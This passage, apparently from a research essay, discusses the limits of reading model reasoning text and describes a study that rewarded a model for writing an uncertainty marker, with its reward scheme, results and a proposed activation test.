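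Even a perfect reader of the reasoning text could not tell why the model wrote "maybe" or turned to another answer at a particular point. Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a warning marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure. The reward was 5 for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it and −2 for a wrong answer without it, so writing the marker earns a higher expected reward when the chance of being right is below 57%. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Any reader can use the marker once it is written, but the model has to produce it first, either from an internal signal or from the text so far. Researchers could test for a readout at that point by changing the activations just before the marker while keeping the earlier text the same.
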